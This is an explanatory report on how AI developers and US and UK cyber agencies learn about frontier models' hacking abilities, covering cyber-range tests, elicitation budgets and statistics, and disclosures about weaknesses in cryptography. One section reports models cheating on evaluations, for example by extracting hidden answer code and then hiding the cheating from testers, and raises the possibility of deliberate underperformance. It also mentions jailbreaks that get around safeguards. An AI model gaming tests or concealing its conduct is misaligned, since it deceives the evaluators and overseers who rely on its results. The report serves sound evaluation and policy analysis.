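# What AI developers and government cyber agencies each know about the hacking ability of frontier models

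## The companies, the agencies and the question of who knows more

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of their models can now break into computer networks with little or no human help. Governments have agencies that break into foreign networks and others that try to prevent break-ins at home. But the companies build the models and usually test them first, so they often learn what a new model could do in a cyberattack before any cyber agency does. The agencies have their own knowledge of foreign networks and of what hostile states are already doing, and they share little of it. Most of the public evidence on how much each side knows comes from the United States and the United Kingdom in 2026.

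### What a frontier model does in an attack

A frontier model is a general-purpose program that takes in text and produces text. The same model can draft a letter, explain a contract or write software. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a second program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. The model uses each result to write its next command, until it reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

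Hacking tests give a model much the same tools a professional would use. In the runs described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent had Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools, and some other security software. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A record that long is more than a model can take in at once, so the software running the agent condensed the earlier parts as it went.

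The task in those runs was a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) with the name "The Last Ones". The aim is to steal protected data from a company's internal database, and the route there has 32 steps. They give a fair picture of how an attack on a network unfolds:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker maps the machines on the network and the software they run.
- Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw in that software, a vulnerability, to make a machine do something its owner never allowed. The code or technique that does this is an exploit.
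- Credential theft: the attacker collects passwords and keys from the captured machine.
- Lateral movement: the attacker uses them to get from one machine to the next.
- Reverse engineering: where an unfamiliar program stands in the way, the attacker takes it apart to see how it works.
- Establishing access and exfiltration: the attacker secures a way into the protected system and copies the data out.

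The difficulty lies in chaining dozens of steps together rather than in any single step. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete this range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range is easier than a real company's network because nobody is defending it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with a foothold in the network.

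### Who attacks, who defends and who tests

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and data (signals intelligence) and protects the government's most sensitive systems and the companies that supply the military. The nominee to lead the agency named these as its two core missions in written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published as *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*.

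US Cyber Command is the military command responsible for cyber attack. Its mission is to plan and carry out cyber operations around the world, according to its *CYBER 101* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists the military's own networks and the country's critical infrastructure among the things it protects. Cyber Command and the NSA have separate legal powers but a single head, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA also determines which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The officer who makes that decision therefore also commands the forces that might want to use those models.

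The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does only defensive work. It issues binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems. Axios reported in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that CISA would normally also help lead the work on how a new AI model could help protect water systems, gas suppliers and similar services. By then, the administration had cut CISA's staff and budget.

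The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing. It was renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a small cyber team that tests how well models find vulnerabilities, write exploits and automate the rest of an attacker's work.

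CAISI's chain of command is not entirely clear. NIST says the centre reports directly to the NIST director, but two White House officials were invited to co-manage it around April 2026, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. According to the same report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

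Britain performs the same functions through different bodies. GCHQ, the country's intelligence, cyber and security agency, takes part in both attack and defence. The National Cyber Force carries out the attacks, and is staffed jointly by GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's science laboratory and the Secret Intelligence Service. The National Cyber Force's *About us* lists protecting military deployments and disrupting terrorist groups among the force's purposes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, handles defence by helping businesses, public bodies and individuals protect their systems and recover from break-ins.

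The AI Security Institute (AISI) only does testing and research. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, outside the intelligence agencies. The government set it up in 2023, and it has since studied more than 30 frontier systems.

This division of labour makes the public record lopsided. CAISI and AISI publish test results but conduct no cyber operations. The organisations that conduct them could best judge whether a test resembles a real operation, but they publish very little. The National Cyber Force does not publicly confirm what happens in its operations because, it says, doing so would help adversaries build better defences.

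### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists use the term information asymmetry when two parties to a deal know different things about something that matters to both. In the usual example, the seller of a second-hand car has driven it for years and knows that the gearbox slips, while the buyer sees only a clean car. The slipping gearbox is hidden information, a fact about the car that one party knows and the other doesn't. If the seller also promises to change the oil before handing over the keys, the buyer can't watch whether he does it. This is hidden action, which concerns the seller's conduct rather than the state of the car.

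To judge what a frontier model can do, a developer has its internal test results, versions of the model without safeguards (the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful tasks), and engineers who have worked with it for months. An agency has what the developer tells it and what it can find out with the access it gets. But the agency may hold secret information too. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, its letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

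The comparison with the car fails in one respect. A seller learns about a slipping gearbox by driving, but a developer has to look for a model's abilities and may miss some. If the developer and the agency are both unaware of the same ability, neither knows more about it than the other, but it may well still be dangerous.

Hidden action is what each side does with the model that the other cannot easily observe. An agency cannot easily see who inside the company is allowed to use a model, or whether the safeguards customers face apply to everyone. The developer has little chance of learning whether an agency used its model to patch a ministry's computers or to break into a foreign ministry's.

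The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, notes that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The test is evidence of what the models can do, but it cannot show whether OpenAI keeps the safeguards working or for whom it lifts them.

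The remedies also differ: more testing and fuller disclosure reduce hidden information, while hidden action calls for monitoring or enforceable terms. Anthropic, for instance, keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. An intelligence agency would probably not accept that kind of supervision of its own operations. The June order provides for conditions on how the government may use a model that a developer shares early, and on keeping it confidential, but these conditions depend a good deal on trust if the developer cannot observe what the agency does.

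### How this differs from buying a weapon

States have long depended on private firms for arms, which raises the question of what is new about frontier models. A defence ministry that wants a missile usually specifies the range and accuracy it needs, pays a contractor to meet them, and tests the missile before accepting it. The contractor still knows more about costs and about faults on the production line, but the ministry asked for the capability and has measured it before the weapon enters service.

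No government agency specified what Claude Mythos Preview should be able to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model, describes it as general-purpose and attributes its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark built on vulnerabilities in real software, against 66.6 for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and that it also led on ordinary programming tests. These results fit Anthropic's explanation but do not prove that better programming caused the better hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI also thinks hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming.

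If that is right, a developer finds out how good its model is at hacking largely by testing it after the fact. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest worry from its internal tests of Mythos Preview was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into small building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one.

Developers do anticipate some of what their models may be able to do. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023, which sets out in advance the levels of ability that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them with no human involved. This is the closest thing in the field to a weapon specification, except that it describes an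 ability the company should be wary of reaching rather than one a contractor is obliged to deliver.

People also learn of a capability in a different order. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of its partner companies had been using the model for several weeks, while the announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with US officials. Models also don't have to pass an acceptance test before they go on sale. The White House order makes sharing models voluntary and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence.

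Unlike a missile's range, a model's hacking ability can also increase when its user spends more on computing. Mythos Preview was still improving on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expects that it would have got further with more tokens. Even a government that tests a model thoroughly on delivery therefore measures only what the model did with a certain budget and certain tools, and someone else may later get better results with more computing or different tools.

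### Events from April to December 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, is a different Anthropic model from Claude Mythos 5, which the US government restricted in June.

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected companies and organisations.
- May 5: The Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
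- June 2: President Trump signed the executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
- June 12: The US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers in order to comply.
- June 30: Anthropic said that the government had lifted the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
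- December 1: AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs with safeguards off, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

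## What it means to know a model's offensive cyber capability

A model's offensive cyber "capability" can mean its score on a test, such as twelve wins in twelve runs on a cyber range. People also use the word for the best performance anyone has got out of the model, how much it helps a particular attacker, and its success against real networks that people are defending. A company or an agency can know a lot about one of these and almost nothing about another.

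### Four things called capability

A test score measures how often one version of a model succeeded at fixed tasks, with fixed tools and a fixed budget. Many scores come from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a string of text (the flag) in a flawed system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. Before April 2025 no model could complete tasks at that level. To judge such a score, a reader needs to know the model version, the number of runs and the token limit.

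Scores also become less informative as a test ages. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's own figures, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, the score fell to 39.0 percent. The older vulnerabilities may have been easier, or they may have appeared in the model's training data. Either way, the first score was a poor guide to how the model handles new vulnerabilities.

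The best performance anyone has got out of a model depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing time to bring out the model's full ability. To establish it, testers need to search seriously with the safeguards off and record what they tried. Two models can have the same score and still differ in their best performance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a dispute in which some people pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. Anthropic may have exaggerated, but the benchmarks may also have been too easy to separate the two models.

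The help a model gives an attacker, often called uplift, is the difference between what the attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker would have achieved with the tools they already had. A researcher could measure it by giving the model to half of a group of similarly skilled people, setting everyone the same target, and comparing the results. For real attackers, the closest equivalent is a record of incidents from before and after they started using AI. Uplift depends heavily on who the attacker is. A state hacking team may save only time by using a model to write exploits the team could have written itself, while a beginner may gain a great deal.

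Britain's NCSC has some evidence of this sort. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. Many ran hacking software on cheap open models, or on models they reached through access bought from illegal resellers. An agency can therefore learn a good deal about uplift from incident reports even if it knows very little about the newest frontier model.

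Success against a real, defended target is the hardest of the four to establish. It requires an authorised attack on a live network whose defenders are free to respond, or a forensic investigation after an actual break-in. Even then, the result depends partly on the target. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so these intrusions are better evidence of how people had stored their passwords than of the limits of the models.

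### Measuring the gap between developer and agency

A little notation helps to separate how much two parties know from how much there is to know. Take one model and one fixed set of attack tasks, and score it from 0 to 100. Let *i* stand for either party, the developer or the agency. Then:

- *C_i* is the best result party *i* has observed, over all the methods it has tried and within the budget it has.
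- *C\** is the true capability, the best result that any method could produce within some stated budget.
- *C\** − *C_i* is party *i*'s elicitation gap, the part of the model's ability it has not yet seen.
- *C_developer* − *C_agency* is the information asymmetry between them.

The definition of *C\** has to include a budget because results keep improving as testers spend more. Suppose that *C\** is 80. These invented figures show three ways in which the developer's and the agency's knowledge might compare:

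| Situation | Developer has seen | Agency has seen | Developer's gap | Agency's gap | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer well ahead | 70 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Nearly level | 55 | 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Agency ahead | 60 | 75 | 20 | 5 | −15 |

When the developer has seen 55 and the agency 50, the agency has missed 30 points of the model's ability, as many as when the developer was at 70. The asymmetry is only 5 points because the developer has missed nearly as much as the agency. A minister who saw only the asymmetry might conclude that the agency is well informed. If the developer handed over everything it knew, the agency would rise from 50 to 55 and would still be 25 points short.

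This is easy to overlook because the asymmetry equals the agency's gap minus the developer's gap, so *C\** cancels out. The two parties can work out the difference between their gaps by comparing notes, but neither can work out its own gap that way, because nobody observes *C\**. A government that sets out to "close the gap with industry" could succeed and still be surprised by the first attacker who finds a better method.

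In the last row, the agency is ahead of the developer. This could happen if its operators know from experience which tools to connect to the model, or how to break an intrusion into steps the model handles well. The agency would have good reason to keep this secret, so outsiders couldn't easily tell that it was ahead, and the developer might keep describing the model as a 60 in good faith.

Subtracting one score from the other only makes sense if both parties set the same tasks under the same rules. They rarely do, so a 70 on a company's private test may be a weaker result than a 50 on an agency's.

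### What a single number leaves out

Hacking involves several different skills, and a model can be excellent at one and mediocre at another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model, includes a set of short tasks that each isolate one skill. The results were:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
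| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The average of the three rises from about 77 to 84 percent, even though the newer model barely improved at evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed. Evasion may matter most to an intelligence agency that wants to stay inside a foreign network for months, and much less to a criminal who intends to encrypt a company's files and demand money the same night.

The developer can therefore be ahead on one skill and the agency on another, in which case neither knows more overall. A joint team can use the better of the two parties' methods, so its best result should be no worse than the higher of *C_developer* and *C_agency*. It can do better than both when an attack needs some skills that only the developer has and others that only the agency has.

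Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack has two stages, getting in and staying undetected, and that the chances of success at each are independent. With the developer's methods, the model gets in 90 percent of the time but stays undetected only 30 percent of the time, so 27 percent of attacks succeed. With the agency's methods, the figures are 50 and 80 percent, so 40 percent succeed. A team that used the developer's methods to get in and the agency's methods to stay undetected would succeed 72 percent of the time. Real methods may not combine this way, however, and the agency would have to show its methods to company staff, which an intelligence service would probably be reluctant to do.

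### How little a failed test proves

A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, especially when there are only a few.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* straight failures at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

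*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 of its test runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26 percent. A model that breaks into the network in one attempt out of four could therefore fail all 10. The limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 failures in a row and to 1 percent after 299. For larger numbers of runs, it is approximately 3 divided by *n*, the number of runs.

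An attacker can usually try more than once, which makes a low success rate more dangerous than it sounds. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail every run in about 35 percent of ten-run tests. An attacker who used it 30 times would have about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula accounts only for bad luck. If the prompt is poor or a tool is broken, every run fails for the same reason, so the runs are not independent. The AI Security Institute found a similar problem in April 2026 with Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete the range, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the institute concluded that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

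The AI Security Institute reported that a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved after further training) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had solved it. An agency that had concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong, even though no new model had been announced.

OpenAI may have had this problem in mind when it wrote, after preliminary tests of its then-upcoming Astra model, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached the level, and it is usually the most a developer can say after a short series of mixed or failed tests.

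### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges provide the most detailed public evidence on whole attacks rather than isolated skills. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute built them because the public capture-the-flag challenges it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

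Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks, according to the AI Security Institute. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far a model got even when it fails to finish. Across ten attempts in April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These averages include both models' progress in unfinished runs, which a count of completed runs would miss.

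The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. These scores alone don't establish that the model improved, because ten attempts each are too few. At 95 percent confidence, 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 out of 10 with about 26 to 88 percent. The model probably did improve, because the later checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower.

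The institute warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. To address this, it created Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The work took five months. According to Constantin, the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

The builders of The Last Ones planted a weak route into the network for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having stronger security controls and, most importantly, no deliberately planted way in, so an attacker has to find a flaw that its builders did not know about.

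GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. At 95 percent confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network under these conditions.

The two Astra models are equal on success rate but differ a good deal in cost:

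| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines repeated the $50 figure, but the median is a better guide to what such an attack costs. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has reported how long a team of human attackers would need.

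The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team was watching the network and responding, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone started looking for them. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This made it easier to navigate, but left fewer forgotten machines to exploit and no employees to trick.

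A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to separate gaining a foothold from the rest of the attack, with one starting point outside the network and one inside it.

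Even with these allowances, the result is strong evidence of a change since April. The institute says that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite scoring 94 percent on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, so a high score on the parts of an attack evidently does not guarantee success at the whole. The institute adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To show that its true success rate was below 1 percent, testers would need the 299 failures, which would cost about $50,000 even at $168 a run.

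The institute thinks the outcome supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal, which is a fair description of what happened on Zero Energy. Irregular, however, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although it found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. Such conclusions depend heavily on what counts as "hardened", for which there is no agreed measure. An agency should therefore be careful with a statement that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, unless it knows what the testers were attacking.

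### How results change with the computing budget

In the AI Security Institute's measurements on hacking tasks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of tokens used per attempt doubles.

For example, suppose a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts with 10 million tokens, and each doubling adds 5 points. It reaches 25 percent with 20 million tokens, 30 percent with 40 million and 40 percent with 160 million. To reach 60 percent it needs 2.56 billion tokens, 256 times the original budget. Each 5-point gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. The line must eventually flatten, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

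If an agency stops at 10 million tokens and a developer stops at 160 million, the agency will measure a score of 20 and the developer 40, even with the same model, prompts and tools. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the budget. An agency that had measured its score at several budgets could at least estimate what it was missing, but an agency with a score at only one budget would have no warning of the gap.

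*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It tested them on two ranges, the 32-step corporate attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of computing used, with no observed plateau. Any plateau lies beyond the highest budget tested, so the best results are lower bounds.

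The institute also ran models with large computing budgets on tests from other fields. According to The Decoder, the extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work. On a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within the standard budget. Hacking is among the tasks that benefit most, because a model can run an exploit, see whether it works, and keep trying until something does.

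The same research found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, and that tasks which take human experts longer need more tokens. The second relationship was fairly regular across 78 of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. A budget that was generous for last year's models and tasks may therefore be too small for this year's, and a tester who keeps it fixed to allow comparison will miss more of the models' ability each year. The institute argues that the usual single score hides the choice of budget. A curve of success against tokens would be more useful to an agency, though it costs more to produce.

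The institute also says that its samples are large enough to show that computing power affects success rates, but too small to estimate the true rates precisely.

### Scores that are too high and models that hold back

*C_i* is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model gets its score without breaking the rules of the test.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's measured capability is much higher if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures, and neither choice is obviously right.

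In its work on cyber evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Cheating is especially hard to judge in hacking tests, because much of hacking is finding unintended ways round a system's rules. A model that breaks into the scoring program has not solved the task, but it has shown a related skill. Testers have to read the records of the runs to decide what a success was worth, and an agency that receives only the final percentage has no records to read.

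A model might also perform below its ability in a test. For example, its training could lead it to do worse on tasks similar to those it was trained to refuse, without any open refusal to alert the testers.

A model that wins every completed run on Zero Energy was evidently not holding back much there. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. More computing or more runs would not necessarily settle which. If a model held back in the same way for everyone, it would lower both *C_developer* and *C_agency*, so the developer and the agency could get matching results that both understate its ability.

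## What developers learn first, and what they miss

The argument that a developer knows more than a cyber agency about a new model's hacking ability has four premises:

- The developer watches the model during training and uses it internally before anyone else can.
- The developer holds versions of the model without safeguards.
- The developer can spend more on elicitation, in both computing and engineers' time.
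- After release, the developer has records of what customers do with the model.

If all four are true, *C_developer* should be higher than *C_agency*, at least for the first weeks or months of the model's life. This conclusion applies to one model at a time. It doesn't mean the developer knows more about hacking in general, or has found most of what its own model can do.

### Testing the premises

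Nobody outside the company can test a new model until the developer lets them, so the developer's early view of it is hard to dispute. During that time, staff who use the model to write software or summarise documents will learn little about its ability to break into networks unless someone sets it that task. Test results may also be out of date within weeks if the developer carries on training the model. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that the earlier one had failed.

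Tests of a version without safeguards measure hacking ability better, because a model that refuses a task gets a low score even though it may be able to do it. Developers have this advantage only while they keep such versions to themselves, and they can give governments access, as OpenAI did when AISI tested its Astra models. Attackers can sometimes unlock some of the same abilities with a jailbreak, a prompt or trick that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

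A national agency could pay for thousands of runs on AISI's hardest range, where the median cost of a successful run is $168, so the premise about spending is weaker than it looks. The agency is more likely to lack engineers who have worked with the model for months and know which prompts and tools suit it, though it may have better hackers. Money matters more in open-ended research, where a result can take an enormous amount of computing and nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

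Usage records show what real attackers tried, which no laboratory test can do, but they cover only requests that reach the developer's own servers. The developer sees nothing when attackers run an open model on their own machines. When attackers buy access from an illegal reseller, the developer sees their requests under someone else's name. The NCSC reported both practices in November 2026.

An agency can buy computing power and borrow a version of the model without safeguards, but it will find it much harder to make up for not having the developer's months of early use or its records of what customers typed.

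### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can happen in those months. Anthropic began using an early version internally in late February 2026, about six weeks before announcing the model, according to its system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a model). In March, Anthropic was still telling the public that Claude Opus 4.6, its best released model, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but an agency that relied on it would have been studying Opus 4.6 while Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview.

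Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both tried to write working exploits for vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The experiment left out the browser's sandbox, a further layer of protection, so an exploit that worked there would not necessarily have taken over a user's computer.

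The company also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. It put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. So that the runs wouldn't all find the same bugs, the company pointed them at different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain bugs. Another run of the model then checked whether each reported bug was real and serious.

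One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the larger figure is the better measure of what it cost to find. A cyber agency with access to the model could easily have paid for the whole search.

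Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of them had no fix at the time, so the company withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April.

Anthropic decided who got the model based on these findings. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers produced something similar, so it chose organisations whose software much of the world depends on. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100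 million in usage credits.

Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to fix as many shared flaws as possible, but it does less for a hospital or a water company, which has to wait for its suppliers' patches and then install them. It also meant a private company decided who learned about the capability first. Two of the partners, Google and Microsoft, develop advanced models themselves, and could try Mythos Preview on their own code while some US agencies had no access.

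### The weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Someone who wants to use a model's skill at writing exploits needs access to the model. In the second half of 2026, developers also learned of weaknesses in cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a key. Knowledge of such a weakness is easier to steal than a model because it can be written down, and others can also discover the weakness independently.

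In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses have always existed and don't affect the post-quantum standards, the newer methods that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. They are also unrelated to the papers Anthropic published on November 30 about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind those standards.

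The knowledge spread in roughly this order:

- Summer 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were in private talks with the Trump administration, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption.
- October: Anthropic put its AI-powered cryptography research on hold, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters report, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).
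- November: Google brought its own research of this kind almost to a standstill, according to the same report.
- By December 2: Some other technology companies had received private briefings. "Yes, we were briefed on something," said the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, whom Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes.
- December 2: The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not name the companies or the cryptography.
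- December 3: Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery and said it had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported.
- December 5: OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses. The Financial Times had reported as much two days earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

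On this record, the developers told the NSA and CAISI months before nearly everyone else found out. But the summer talks, as VandeHei describes them, were about progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That was a general warning, and it isn't clear when the government first received a report of a particular weakness. Both companies say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and that they won't publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check how many days or weeks later the government found out.

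The joint statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too, and keeping them secret would become less useful each month.

#### How serious the agencies said it was

The US government published two descriptions of the threat on December 2 that sound different. In a notice to the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, the NSA described "a significant threat" and told them to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. But in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, the agency said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

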